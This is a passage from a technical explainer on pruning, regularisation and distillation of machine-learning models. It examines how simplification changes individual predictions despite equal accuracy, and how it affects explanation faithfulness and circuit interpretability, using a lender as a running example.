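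where $g$ is the slope of the loss with respect to that weight and $h$ its curvature, meaning how fast the slope itself changes. Training stops where the slopes are close to zero, so the first term almost vanishes. Removing a weight $w$ means changing it by $\delta = -w$, which leaves

$$\Delta L \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,h\,w^2.$$

Suppose one weight is 0.5 with curvature 10 and another is 1.0 with curvature 1. Removing the first raises the loss by about ½ × 10 × 0.25 = 1.25, and removing the second raises it by about ½ × 1 × 1 = 0.5. Pruning by size would remove the first weight because it is smaller, which raises the loss two and a half times as much as removing the second.

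Optimal Brain Damage (1990) is based on this formula. It treats each weight separately, but weights interact. Suppose the two weights in the example have a cross-curvature of 2, so that moving one changes the slope for the other. Removing both then raises the loss by 1.25 + 0.5 + 2 × 0.5 × 1.0 = 2.75, compared with 1.75 when the separate estimates are added. The interaction can also reduce the damage. If only the smaller weight is removed and the other is free to move, the loss rises least when the other grows from 1.0 to 2.0, and the increase is 0.75 instead of 1.25. Optimal Brain Surgeon (1993) calculates such adjustments directly, while retraining finds them by trial and error. Calculating them exactly is impractical for large networks, because a network with 25 million weights has more than 300 trillion pairs.

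SNIP, a more recent method, uses the slope and ignores the curvature. It scores each weight by $|w \times g|$ and removes those with the lowest scores. These scores would be of little use at the end of training, when every slope is close to zero, so SNIP computes them before training.

All the loss-based rules estimate the average change in loss over the training data. If removing a weight raises the loss by 1.0 for one applicant in 200 and leaves everyone else unaffected, the average rises by only 0.005. Removing the weight therefore appears to do little harm, even though the network may need it to classify an unusual kind of applicant correctly.

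### Cutting back a decision tree

With a decision tree, one can see exactly which predictions pruning changes. The usual method replaces a lower branch with a leaf that predicts the most common class among the training cases that reached the branch, and keeps the change if accuracy on held-out data does not fall. Predictions change only for cases that reach the branch and were previously assigned a different class.

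Pruning often changes predictions for rare classes. Zhou, Hamlen and colleagues (2026), in *Robust and Explainable Divide-and-Conquer Learning for Intrusion Detection*, trained trees to recognise attacks in network traffic, then merged them into one tree and pruned it. On a dataset with 15 types of traffic, they reduced the trees by a factor of up to 4,500, to 177 nodes, with no loss of accuracy. But the F1 score, which is more sensitive than accuracy to mistakes on rare classes, fell because the pruning had removed branches for those classes. Six of the attack types in that dataset each made up at most 1 per cent of the traffic. On another dataset, with 20 equally common types, a 293-fold reduction lowered neither accuracy nor F1.

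### How equal accuracy hides changed predictions

As with a surrogate, the change in accuracy after pruning is $(q - p)/n$, where $p$ of the $n$ test inputs go from right to wrong and $q$ from wrong to right. If another $r$ move from one wrong class to another, then

$$\text{share of changed predictions} = \frac{p + q + r}{n}.$$

New errors and corrected errors offset each other in the change in accuracy, but both count towards the share of predictions that change. *One Checkpoint, Four Converters* (Rane, 2026) gives an example from quantisation, which stores a model's numbers in fewer bits but, unlike pruning, removes none of them. Rane converted ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, to 8-bit numbers and tested it on 7,854 photographs. The conversion corrected 102 errors and introduced 114, so accuracy fell by 0.15 percentage points (12 photographs). But the predicted class changed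 for 4.07 per cent of the photographs, about 320. The remaining 104 or so must have moved from one wrong class to another.

Another useful measure is the share of the original model's correct predictions that the simplified model also gets right. *Are We Evaluating VLM Token Pruning Right?* (2026) recommends it for models that answer questions about images. The small tree that replaced the lender's forest was wrong on 40 of the 900 cases the forest had predicted correctly, so its share was 95.6 per cent.

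### Early evidence from image networks

Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019), in *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, gave an early demonstration of the problem. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, they trained 30 networks without pruning and 30 more at each of four pruning levels, gradually removing the smallest weights during training. For each of 50,000 test photographs, they compared the unpruned networks' most frequent prediction with that of the pruned networks. They also tested whether each class gained or lost accuracy relative to the overall change.

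| Weights removed | Accuracy | Photographs whose most common prediction differs | Classes with a significant relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.68% | – | – |
| 30% | 76.46% | 1,819 | 68 |
| 50% | 75.87% | 2,193 | 170 |
| 70% | 75.02% | 3,073 | 372 |
| 90% | 72.60% | 5,136 | 637 |
| None, but weights rounded to 16 bits | 76.65% | 2,019 | 58 |

The last row is a useful check because rounding to 16 bits barely alters a network. It still produced 2,019 disagreements, more than removing 30 per cent of the weights did, which suggests that many of the disagreements at 30 per cent are chance variation between groups of networks. With 1,000 classes and a significance threshold of 5 per cent, about 50 classes should also appear affected by chance alone. The evidence is much stronger at 70 and 90 per cent, where the numbers are far above what chance would produce and the classes that did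 worse lost more on average than the others gained.

The disputed photographs were hard even for unpruned networks, which classified 40 per cent of a sample of them correctly, compared with 77 per cent of all test photographs. Hooker and colleagues had 85 people examine 1,230 photographs, some disputed and some not. The participants judged the official label wrong or inadequate for 20 per cent of the disputed photographs and 9 per cent of the others. Forty-four per cent of the disputed photographs required a fine distinction, such as between a rock crab and a fiddler crab, compared with 9 per cent of the others. Some of the changed predictions were therefore for photographs with no clearly correct label.

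In *Understanding the Impact of Model Pruning on Long-Tail Forgetting and Explanation Reliability*, Khalid, Saleem and colleagues (2026) pruned classifiers for chest X-rays and skin lesions using four methods. With every method, performance generally fell earlier and further on rare classes than on common ones. The X-ray training data contain 44,625 images with no finding and only 88 of the rarest condition. Khalid and colleagues suggest that networks develop overlapping ways of recognising common diseases but have few for rare ones. Pruning rules based on average loss would also harm rare classes more, because 88 images barely influence an average over 78,506.

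### Counting changed predictions in newer models

Later studies compare a single model before and after compression, which is closer to what a lender needs to know. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues, 2024) does this for language models answering test questions. Six kinds of quantisation left accuracy within two percentage points of the original on seven tasks, but all except the mildest turned many right answers wrong and wrong answers right, in up to 13.6 per cent of cases. These figures exclude changes from one wrong answer to another, and including them would raise the figures for multiple-choice tests by 20 to 40 per cent.

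Pruning a model with 13 billion weights produced the same pattern, whether by dropping its last layers or by applying Wanda, which multiplies each weight's size by the typical size of its input and removes the weights with the lowest scores. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, barely changed at first, while the number of changed answers rose steadily with each further cut.

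The match between gains and losses is surprising, because a wrong answer to a four-option question can change to three other options, only one of which is right. Dutta and colleagues attribute it to the margin, the gap in probability between a model's first and second choices. Compression acts like small random noise, which can change an answer only when the margin is small, and models tend to have smaller margins when they are wrong. In a 70-billion-weight model reduced to 4 bits, 5.0 per cent of the correct MMLU answers changed and 13.2 per cent of the incorrect ones. At these rates, a model that was right on half of the questions would lose 2.5 correct answers per hundred questions and change 6.6 wrong ones. If a third of those became right, it would gain 2.2, and its accuracy would hardly change. A more accurate model would lose more than it gained, unless its changed wrong answers became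 right more often than chance, which Dutta and colleagues say usually happens.

Khan and Tiwari's experiments on Laya show how much the number depends on what engineers remove and which inputs they test. They tested Laya on 1,494 items written and labelled by language models, and on 800 public exam questions of a type it had never seen. Most of the 1,494 items were of kinds Laya had trained on, and the original model was right on 87.3 per cent of them all. None of the versions in the table was retrained.

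| Part removed | Accuracy on the 1,494 items | Changed predictions, familiar kinds of item | Changed predictions, public exam questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last 4 of 28 layers | 87.5% | 0.5% | 3.8% |
| Last 6 layers | 87.2% | 0.9% | 9.1% |
| Last 8 layers | 86.9% | 2.5% | 24.2% |
| Smallest 30% of weights | 85.2% | 7.4% | 29.4% |
| 10% of the neurons in the main layers | 78.2% | 17.4% | 51.5% |
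| 4 of 16 attention heads per layer | 73.7% | 27.6% | 56.8% |
| Nothing, but weights rounded to 8 bits | 87.5% | 0.5% | 3.4% |

The effect of deleting a layer depends heavily on its position. Deleting the last six layers changed fewer than 1 per cent of predictions on the 1,494 items, while deleting only the first layer changed 70 per cent.

Every version changed more predictions on the exam questions. Laya answered only 37 per cent of them correctly, when guessing would give 25, so its margins were small and many of its answers were close to arbitrary. Deleting eight layers changed 194 of the 800 answers, almost a quarter, but raised accuracy by only half a point, because 53 answers went from right to wrong and 57 from wrong to right. A lender that tests a pruned model only on familiar kinds of applicant could seriously underestimate how many predictions pruning will change for new kinds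 of applicant.

Pruning can also lower a model's confidence without changing the class it predicts. After Khan and Tiwari deleted the last seven layers, Laya's average confidence fell from 92 to 35 per cent, although about 99 per cent of its predictions stayed the same. They could largely correct this by rescaling the probabilities. Without that correction, a bank that sends uncertain cases to staff would start sending them most of its cases.

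In language models, the shift in probabilities does predict the number of changes. Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, tested 802 compressed or otherwise altered copies of 19 models, some of them pruned by weight size, by Wanda or by layer removal. Felicio measured how often the most probable next word changed, and compared this with the total variation between the two sets of probabilities,

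$$\text{TV} = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{v} |p(v) - q(v)|,$$

where $p(v)$ and $q(v)$ are the probabilities that the original and the altered copy give to word $v$. Averaged over a text, the share of changed predictions was typically 1.05 times the total variation, and between 0.89 and 1.29 times in 95 per cent of the copies. The rule fails for Laya without its last eight layers, where the total variation was 61 per cent but only 2.4 per cent of predictions changed. Deleting those layers made Laya's probabilities much more even but mostly left the same answer on top.

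Multiple-choice tests may hide other changes entirely, because a pruned model can still pick an answer from a list when it no longer produces that answer unprompted. *The Benchmark Illusion* (2026) describes a language model that answered "Around 1427" when asked when the Azores were discovered. After pruning, it answered "the 15th century", but still picked the exact date from a list of options. The new answer was marked wrong, which was harsh because 1427 is in the 15th century.

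Changed predictions are concentrated among close decisions, so they are fairly easy to look for. Across six ways of compressing Laya, 23.4 per cent of predictions changed among the fifth of items on which the original was least confident, against 2.6 per cent among the most confident fifth. Rane used this pattern to build a test, picking from 2,000 spare training photographs the 200 on which the original network's first two choices were closest and running them through the converted versions. Forty versions of the image networks changed at least 0.5 per cent of predictions on the full test set, and all forty also changed the prediction for at least one of the 200. One 8-bit version of ResNet-50 changed the predictions for 51 of the 200 close cases but only 10 of 200 random ones. The lender could test a pruned model on its borderline applicants this way. A badly damaged network also changes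 confident predictions, but its accuracy then usually falls enough for an ordinary test to detect.

### Does pruning make explanations more faithful?

People sometimes hope that a pruned network will be easier to explain because it has fewer parts. Researchers usually study this by measuring explanation faithfulness, which is how well the features an explanation identifies match those the model relies on. They use an explanation method to score every pixel or word, then remove the highest-scoring ones. If the explanation is faithful, the model's accuracy or confidence should fall sharply.

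Suwal and colleagues report that pruning improved faithfulness in traffic-sign classifiers. *Don't Go Breaking My LLM* (Tropeano, Maistro and colleagues, 2026) reports that pruning usually reduced faithfulness in language models. Khalid and colleagues found that, for medical images, the effect depended on the pruning method.

| | Suwal and colleagues | Tropeano and colleagues | Khalid and colleagues |
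|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Two image networks, on US and German traffic signs | Five language models with 4 to 8 billion weights, on eight tasks | Two image networks, on chest X-rays and skin lesions |
| Removed | 10 to 20% of weights or units | Up to 16 of 32 or 36 attention layers | Up to 95% of single weights |
| Retraining | With and without | None described | Only for two of the four methods |
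| Explanations | Three methods based on slopes | LIME and Kernel SHAP, which query the model | Grad-CAM, based on slopes in an inner layer |
| Effect of removing top features | Fall in accuracy | Fall in confidence | Fall in confidence, relative to its starting level |
| Finding | More faithful on US signs | Less faithful in most comparisons | Stable for two methods, collapse for the others |

The traffic-sign results only partly support Suwal and colleagues' conclusion that pruning "consistently enhances interpretability". When they removed the most important pixels from the US signs, accuracy fell faster in nearly all the pruned networks than in the unpruned ones. On the German signs, the curves for pruned and unpruned networks overlapped. Pruned networks may also be more sensitive to missing pixels in general, which would make accuracy fall faster even if the explanation were no better.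 Removing random pixels for comparison would help to test this. Pruning also lowered one network's accuracy on the US signs from 97.6 per cent to between 91.3 and 95.4 per cent.

Suwal and colleagues also say that the pruned networks' explanations look cleaner and more focused, but their measurements don't support this. They measured focus with a Gini index of how unevenly importance is spread over the pixels. For that network on the US signs, pruning after training changed the index by at most 0.01 in either direction, and pruning before training made the explanations less focused.

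Tropeano and colleagues tested more models and tasks, and their results are erratic. One of their measures is comprehensiveness, the average fall in the model's confidence after removing the 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 per cent of words that the explanation ranks highest. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, removing eight attention layers from Llama-2 reduced comprehensiveness from 0.282 to 0.112, while accuracy fell by only about one point. Removing one layer from Llama-3 reduced it from 0.384 to 0.088 with almost no change in accuracy, but removing four gave 0.342. On a tweet sentiment task, removing eight layers from Llama-3 raised comprehensiveness from 0.016 to 0.217. Overall, they found that faithfulness fell in 67 of 80 combinations of model, task and explanation method.

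Some of this loss may come from the way it is measured. Suppose removing the key words lowers the original model's confidence from 90 per cent to 50 per cent, a fall of 40 points. If pruning lowers the model's starting confidence to 60 per cent, removing the same words might lower it by only 10 points, even though the model still relies on them. Tropeano and colleagues point out that average confidence declined as they removed layers. Khalid and colleagues reduce this problem by dividing the fall by the starting confidence.

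In the medical study, faithfulness held up across the whole range of pruning for SNIP and for GraSP, a method that chooses weights to keep the network trainable. When Khalid and colleagues removed the smallest weights instead, faithfulness held up at low and moderate levels of pruning, then collapsed at about the same point as the networks' predictive performance. When they removed random weights, it collapsed almost immediately. They attribute the better results of SNIP and GraSP to the use of gradients in choosing weights, but their design cannot separate this from the effect of training after pruning, because they trained the networks after pruning with SNIP and GraSP but not after removing small or random weights.

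Grad-CAM itself also breaks down under heavy pruning. It uses gradients inside the network to weight the parts of an image. In one X-ray network, 29 per cent of those gradients were close to zero before pruning. After 95 per cent of the weights were removed, the figure was 30 per cent with SNIP, 76 per cent with GraSP and 100 per cent with pruning that removed the smallest weights. When every gradient is near zero, Grad-CAM has almost nothing to display, which explains the blank images it produced for some pruned networks. Near-zero gradients don't fully explain differences in faithfulness, because GraSP's explanations stayed faithful even though many of its gradients were close to zero.

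The three studies' results conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Both image studies found that pruning of around 20 per cent preserved or improved faithfulness, with or without retraining. Khalid and colleagues found serious harm only from random removal or from heavy pruning that also ruined the predictions. The language-model results are harder to reconcile with these findings, since removing just one of 32 layers could change the scores. That may be because removing a whole layer is a cruder form of pruning, because nothing was retrained, or because confidence changed for unrelated reasons. Testing these explanations would require pruning the same model in both ways, with and without retraining, and using the same measure throughout.

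An explanation of the original model may not be faithful to the pruned one, even if both make the same predictions. Suwal and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment by Hanxiao Tan in which removing unimportant neurons left the predictions unchanged but made the explanations collapse. This can happen if pruning shifts the model's scores without changing the top-scoring class, or if the explanation method uses the network's internal layers, as Grad-CAM does.

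### Smaller, better explained or readable

A pruned model may be smaller, it may have more faithful explanations, and a person may be able to read it, but evidence for one of these claims is not evidence for the others.

Setting single weights to zero does not reduce the amount of computation on ordinary hardware, so even the claim that pruning makes a model smaller needs qualification. Vidal and Ferry distinguish transparency, where people can follow the model itself, from explainability, where an algorithm produces an account of what the model does. They call simplicity a practical proxy for transparency, but pruning rarely makes a large network simple enough to follow. Removing 95 per cent of ResNet-50's roughly 25.6 million weights leaves 1.3 million, and Laya without its last six layers has 348 million. A person still needs LIME, Grad-CAM or a surrogate to explain such a network's decisions.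 Pruning did make the 177-node intrusion-detection tree readable, because each node is a test that a person can check and few enough remain to read in an afternoon.

An explanation can also keep looking sensible to people after it has stopped describing the model well. Tropeano and colleagues asked four people to mark the words relevant to each task, and compared their choices with the words that LIME and Kernel SHAP ranked highest. Agreement fell only slightly as the researchers removed layers, even where faithfulness changed a great deal.

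## Regularisation: training the model to be simple

Regularisation favours simple models during training, instead of cutting parts from a finished model. It minimises the loss plus $\lambda$ times a measure of complexity. At $\lambda = 0$, complexity has no penalty. At a very large $\lambda$, the model that minimises this sum usually gives every applicant the same answer. Engineers therefore train models at several values of $\lambda$ and compare them on held-out data. The choice of complexity measure matters just as much, because a model can be simple by one measure and still be impossible to follow.

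### Why an L1 penalty sets weights to zero

The L1 penalty, which the LASSO uses, is the sum of the weights' absolute sizes. Suppose that a weight's best value without a penalty is $a$, and that moving it to $w$ raises the loss by $\tfrac{1}{2}(w - a)^2$, whatever the other weights are. If $a$ is positive, moving the weight up from zero at first lowers the loss at a rate of $a$, while the penalty grows at a rate of $\lambda$. If $a$ is smaller than $\lambda$, the move costs more than it gains and the weight stays at exactly zero. If $a$ is larger, the weight grows until the two rates are equal, at $a - \lambda$. The same holds for negative weights, so

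$$w = \operatorname{sign}(a)\,\max(|a| - \lambda,\ 0).$$

With $\lambda = 0.5$, the penalty reduces the size of each weight by 0.5, stopping at zero. Suppose the lender scores applicants on income, years in the present job and existing debt, each measured relative to the average, and approves those with a positive score. Weights of (2.0, 0.4, −0.3) become (1.5, 0, 0), so the formula now uses only income. An applicant with the features (−0.1, 1, 0) has a slightly below-average income and a long time in the job. The old score is 2.0 × (−0.1) + 0.4 × 1 = 0.2, so the lender approves the application. The new score is 1.5 × (−0.1) = −0.15, so the lender declines it.

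The decision changed because the weight on job history became zero. The smaller income weight had no effect, since weights of (2.0, 0, 0) would give every applicant the same class as (1.5, 0, 0). If the other two features lie between −1 and 1, they used to contribute between −0.7 and 0.7 to the score, so predictions can change only for applicants whose income feature is between −0.35 and 0.35.

An L2 penalty, which uses squared weights, shrinks weights without removing features in this way. Its slope approaches zero as a weight does, so it pushes small weights toward zero only weakly. In the same example, a penalty of $\tfrac{1}{2}\lambda w^2$ divides every weight by 1.5, giving about (1.33, 0.27, −0.20). No applicant's class changes, but the formula still has three features.

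A drawback of L1 is that nobody can tell from $\lambda$ how many features will remain, which Vidal and Ferry call weak, indirect control. The direct alternatives are an L0 penalty, which counts the nonzero weights, and a fixed limit on their number. Both are much harder to optimise, since 40 features have about a trillion possible subsets and the general problem is NP-hard. But Vidal and Ferry describe work from 2016 that found provably best sparse linear models, more accurate than the LASSO's, with hundreds to a few thousand candidate features. A recent method that runs on graphics processors handles up to 100,000.

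### Training a network to resemble a small tree

Using few features makes a linear formula readable, but not a neural network, because even a few dozen neurons involve too many calculations to follow by hand. *Beyond Sparsity* (Wu, Hughes and colleagues, 2017) proposed tree regularisation, which penalises a network according to how long a decision tree would have to be to reproduce its predictions. This length is closer to a reader's effort than the number of features is.

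To calculate the penalty at any point in training, one fits a surrogate tree to the network's predictions on a set of training inputs, prunes it, and averages the number of splits each input passes on its way to a leaf. If 90 per cent of inputs reach a leaf after two splits and the rest after twelve, the average path length is three. Wu and colleagues preferred this to the total number of splits, which would penalise a tree that is short for most inputs but needs complicated logic for a few unusual ones.

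Training adjusts weights by following slopes, but this penalty has no useful slope. A tiny change to one weight usually leaves every predicted class, and therefore the tree, unchanged. When a prediction does flip, the tree may change abruptly. Wu and colleagues therefore used a second, very small network to estimate the path length from the main network's weights. They trained it on pairs of weights and true path lengths, collected as the main network learned, and added pairs from random weights and from separate training runs. The estimate changes smoothly with the weights, so the main network can minimise its loss plus $\lambda$ times the estimate. Because the main network's weights keep changing, they refitted the estimator every 25 passes through the data, using recent pairs. On a speech task this added only about 4 per cent to the average training time.

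They tested the method on networks that read a sequence one step at a time and store information from earlier steps in a set of units. One task used hourly records of 11,786 intensive-care patients with sepsis to predict five outcomes, including whether a patient needed mechanical ventilation. Another used recorded speech to recognise consonants that stop the flow of air, such as "b" and "g". The scores are AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5. Path lengths for the sepsis task are totals over five trees, one per outcome.

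| Task | Model | $\lambda$ | AUC | Path length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ventilation | Network, 100 units | 0 | 0.878 | 94.2 |
| Ventilation | Network, 100 units | 70 | 0.881 | 61.0 |
| Ventilation | Network, 100 units | 2,000 | 0.834 | 48.2 |
| Ventilation | Network, 100 units | 5,000 | 0.675 | 26.1 |
| Ventilation | Network, 5 units | 0 | 0.880 | 45.4 |
| Ventilation | Ordinary decision tree | – | 0.851 | 76.2 |
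| Speech | Network, 75 units | 0 | 0.962 | 69.0 |
| Speech | Network, 75 units | 10 | 0.929 | 46.7 |
| Speech | Network, 75 units | 500 | 0.900 | 28.4 |
| Speech | Network, 75 units | 1,000 | 0.708 | 17.2 |
| Speech | Network, 5 units | 0 | 0.945 | 49.3 |
| Speech | Ordinary decision tree | – | 0.867 | 59.2 |

A moderate penalty shortened the sepsis trees by about a third without lowering their AUC, but a strong one made the predictions much worse. The best result is probably the speech network at $\lambda = 500$, which predicted better than an ordinary decision tree even though the tree that describes the network has paths less than half as long as the ordinary tree's.

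Wu and colleagues mainly compare tree regularisation with L1 and L2 penalties on the same large network, and tree regularisation did better than both where trees were short. Their results for five-unit networks suggest an option that needs less computation, which they do not discuss: training a small network without a penalty. On the sepsis task, such a network had a higher AUC and shorter trees than the large network at $\lambda = 2{,}000$. Using a small network worked less well on records of HIV patients, where a five-unit network predicted deaths with an AUC of 0.681 and a total path length of 58, while a 100-unit network at $\lambda = 300$ had an AUC of 0.818 and a path length of 54.

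A sepsis specialist examined two of the trees and found the ventilation tree sensible because it relied on measures of breathing. The tree for deaths in hospital gave a high risk to some young patients without organ failure and a low risk to some with organ failure, which led to hypotheses about variables missing from the data. The trees were also fairly stable when the penalty was strong. On an artificial task, seven of ten training runs from different random starting points produced trees with the same structure.

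### A more faithful tree, but of a different network

In their simplest demonstration, Wu and colleagues scattered points in a square, labelled them by whether they lay above a parabola, and flipped some labels near the curve. With a strong L1 or L2 penalty, the boundary between the network's two classes became a straight line, whereas with tree regularisation it became a few steps parallel to the axes. A small tree's boundary can only consist of such steps, so the tree describes the tree-regularised network much better than it could describe one whose boundary is a smooth curve.

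A surrogate fitted afterwards can therefore have high fidelity because training has made the network more like the surrogate. On the eleven medical and speech outcomes, the trees agreed with their penalised networks on between 81 and 93 per cent of test cases, so at the lower end the tree still misdescribes about one prediction in five. Wu and colleagues give no matching figures for unpenalised networks, so these results do not show how much the penalty helped.

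High fidelity to the new network is also weaker evidence of fidelity to the old one. Suppose a tree agrees with a penalised network on 97 per cent of applicants, and the penalised network classifies 8 per cent of applicants differently from the network it replaced. The tree then disagrees with the old network on between 5 and 11 per cent. A lender that used the tree to explain last year's decisions would overstate its fidelity by quoting the 97 per cent figure.

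*Optimizing for Interpretability in Deep Neural Networks with Tree Regularization* (Wu and Parbhoo, 2019) presents a regional version for tasks where a single tree fits poorly. The user divides the inputs into groups that make sense to people, and the penalty encourages the network to resemble a small tree within each group. A lender might use first-time and returning borrowers as the groups.

### Transformers with few connections

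Tree regularisation makes a network's predictions easier to imitate but does not simplify its internal calculations. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) tried to simplify the calculations themselves. They trained small transformers, the kind of network behind current language models, on Python code. A transformer predicts the next token in a text, which is a word or part of one, so it is a classifier with one class per token. These models had 2,048 classes.

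Gao and colleagues imposed sparsity as a limit instead of a penalty. After every training step, they kept the largest weights in each weight matrix and set the others to zero. They usually tightened the limit over the first half of training, until only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero in the sparsest models. This differs from ordinary pruning because a zeroed weight can return if a later step makes it large enough, and the network has most of its training to adapt. They also tried a smooth approximation to an L0 penalty on a small test task, but the models trained with it predicted slightly worse at every level of sparsity.

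To test whether the sparse model was easier to understand, they wrote 20 tasks in which the model must choose between two tokens, such as a single or a double closing quotation mark. For each task they searched for the smallest part of the network that could still do it, called a circuit. They froze everything outside the circuit at its average activation and required a loss of 0.15, equivalent to giving the right token a probability of about 86 per cent. They measured a circuit's size by counting the nonzero weights connecting its parts. On average, circuits in the sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary, dense model that predicted code equally well.

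The circuit for quotation marks has nine connections. An early layer produces two signals, one that detects any opening quotation mark and one that distinguishes single from double. A later attention head, a component that copies information from earlier tokens to later ones, uses the first signal to find the quotation mark and the second to copy its type to the end of the string.

Another circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two, by averaging a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text. Gao and colleagues predicted from this that a long list would dilute the signal and cause a mistake. The full sparse model made this mistake, and so did dense models of similar ability. This successful prediction is better evidence of understanding than a small circuit alone, but the analysis took about a day of a researcher's work per circuit, and they studied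 only three circuits in such detail.

When the total number of weights is fixed, making a model sparser shrinks its circuits but makes it worse at predicting code. A larger model with the same number of nonzero weights has smaller circuits and predicts better, but most of its weights are zeros that current hardware still has to process. Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of comparable ability. They also could not keep circuits understandable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey from November 2026, still lists both problems.

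### Checking the circuits

Drori (2026), in *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, repeated the main experiment with models trained on simple stories. Sparse models had clearly smaller circuits on two of three tasks, and the result on the third was weaker. But Drori found that the search for a circuit can produce a mechanism that the full model does not use. In one test, the search was given the nonsense task of following a male name with "is" and a female name with "when", and it still found a circuit of about 30 parts with over 95 per cent accuracy. The sensible version, choosing "he" or "she", took about ten parts.

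In another test, the model had to choose "him" or "her" to match the first of two names. Drori ran the search on sentences where the two people had opposite sexes, so a circuit could also succeed by choosing the pronoun that didn't match the second name. When both people had the same sex, the full model was right 81 per cent of the time, but many of the circuits were wrong almost every time, so they cannot have been doing what the model did.

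Drori blames the search method, not sparse training. Most of these experiments also set the rest of the network to zero instead of its average, which gave smaller but perhaps less accurate circuits. Gao and colleagues had checked that removing a circuit from the full model ruined the model's performance on the task, but the circuit could still behave differently once isolated.

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, avoided the search by examining one weight at a time. They set a weight to zero, recorded where the model's predictions changed most, and had a language model write a short rule for when the weight matters. A rule passed if restoring the weight only where the rule applied undid at least three-quarters of the change, and restoring it everywhere else undid at most a quarter. They then repeated the test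 on new text. Sparse training increased the share of weights that passed reliably, but most still did not. About 15 per cent of the nonzero weights passed in Gao and colleagues' model and 9.6 per cent in Drori's sparse model, compared with 1.5 per cent in a dense model with the same architecture as Drori's.

### Sparse versions of existing models

OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) suggests reducing the compute required by either training sparse models more efficiently or extracting sparse circuits from existing dense models. Gao and colleagues made a first attempt at extraction by training a sparse model alongside a finished dense one, with "bridges" at every layer that translate each model's activations into the other's. Training rewarded accurate translation, as well as output close to the dense model's when a calculation began in one model and finished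 in the other.

They then changed one signal in the sparse model, translated the change and applied it to the dense model. Reversing the signal for the type of quotation mark sharply raised the dense model's probability of a single quote after a double one. A similar edit on a second task had a weaker effect. Here the sparse model is a surrogate, but two experiments are too few to show how completely it describes the dense model.

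In *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025) retrain a finished model with a penalty on the links through which attention heads pass information between tokens. The user sets the highest acceptable loss, and the algorithm adjusts the strength of the penalty to stay near it. GPT-2, an early language model, kept 0.22 per cent of its links, while its loss rose from 3.48 to about 3.50. On texts of 64 tokens, each head can link 2,080 pairs if a token may attend to itself and everything before it, so about five links per head remained. A model with 7 billion weights kept 0.44 per cent. Retraining takes far less computation than training from scratch, but it alters the model, and predictions can change even when the loss is nearly equal, just as they can after pruning when accuracy is equal. Draye and colleagues recommend also penalising differences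 from the original model's probabilities.

In *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026) approximate a dense weight matrix by the product of two sparse ones, chosen to give nearly the same outputs on a small sample of text. Each unit between the two matrices connects to only a few inputs and a few outputs. The basic version of the method requires no retraining, and they applied it to one matrix at a time in models of up to 27 billion weights. When they replaced all 48 attention and neuron matrices in the smallest GPT-2, the small errors could accumulate, so they trained the remaining weights further.

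### When a simpler model loses little

A penalised model is a new model, so the lender cannot use it to explain why its forest declined somebody last month. If the lender uses it for future decisions, some predictions will change, but the loss of accuracy may be small. Many different models often predict almost equally well, which Breiman called the Rashomon effect. Vidal and Ferry argue that one can then choose a simpler model without losing performance. For example, the tree of about 16 leaves matched its forest's accuracy on the FICO data. Some researchers conclude that people should use readable models from the start for important decisions.

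*Beyond Sparsity* reports less encouraging results. For ventilation, logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of the features into a probability, had an AUC of 0.824, compared with 0.893 for the best unpenalised network. For speech, the figures were 0.775 and 0.962. Part of the gap is due to the data each model received. The logistic regressions had one weight per measurement and a constant, so they evidently used only current measurements, while the networks could also use earlier ones. A simple model with a few well-chosen summaries of the past, such as the change in breathing rate over six hours, might have come closer. The lender can find out how close simple models come in its own case only by training them on its own data.

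The Rashomon effect also explains why a simple model that matches the forest's accuracy may describe it badly. Equally accurate models can rely on different features, so a formula that leaves out job history is no evidence that the forest does too.

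## Distillation: training a smaller model as a replacement

A distilled student learns from its teacher's outputs, whereas a penalised model usually learns from the data alone. The student is often more accurate than if it had been trained on the true classes, but it agrees with its teacher much less often than one might expect from the name "distillation".

### From born-again trees to small networks

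Breiman and Shang introduced an early version of distillation in 1996, the year TREPAN appeared. According to *Born-Again Neural Networks* (Furlanello, Lipton and colleagues, 2018), Breiman and Shang trained single trees to match the performance of predictors made of many trees, and called the results born-again trees. Part of the attraction was that people can supposedly read a single tree.

Buciluă, Caruana and Niculescu-Mizil (2006) wanted a smaller model, not a readable one. *Do Deep Nets Really Need to be Deep?* (Ba and Caruana, 2014) describes the 2006 method, which trains a single network to reproduce the scores a large ensemble gives to unlabelled data. The small networks had a thousandth of the ensemble's weights and were often just as accurate.

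Ba and Caruana used the same method to test whether networks need many layers. On a speech task, a network with one hidden layer of 8,000 neurons had an error rate of 23.1 per cent when trained on the true classes. A network of about the same size had an error rate of 21.6 per cent when trained on the scores of nine deeper networks. This was slightly better than a network with three hidden layers and about as many weights (21.9 per cent), but worse than the nine deeper networks combined (18.5 per cent). A network with one hidden layer could therefore represent a better solution than training on the true classes had produced.

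Ba and Caruana suggest several reasons why a teacher's outputs are easier to learn from than the true classes. The teacher may correct labelling errors, and its probabilities reflect uncertainty, whereas the true classes are all or nothing. Its outputs also depend only on the recorded features. Suppose two borrowers have identical records, but one repaid and the other defaulted after an illness that the records don't mention. The teacher gives both borrowers the same probability of repayment, even though their true classes differ.

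### The distillation loss

Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, gave the method its name and its usual form. A network first computes a score $z_c$ for each class $c$, then converts the scores into probabilities:

$$p_c(T) = \frac{e^{z_c/T}}{\sum_k e^{z_k/T}}.$$

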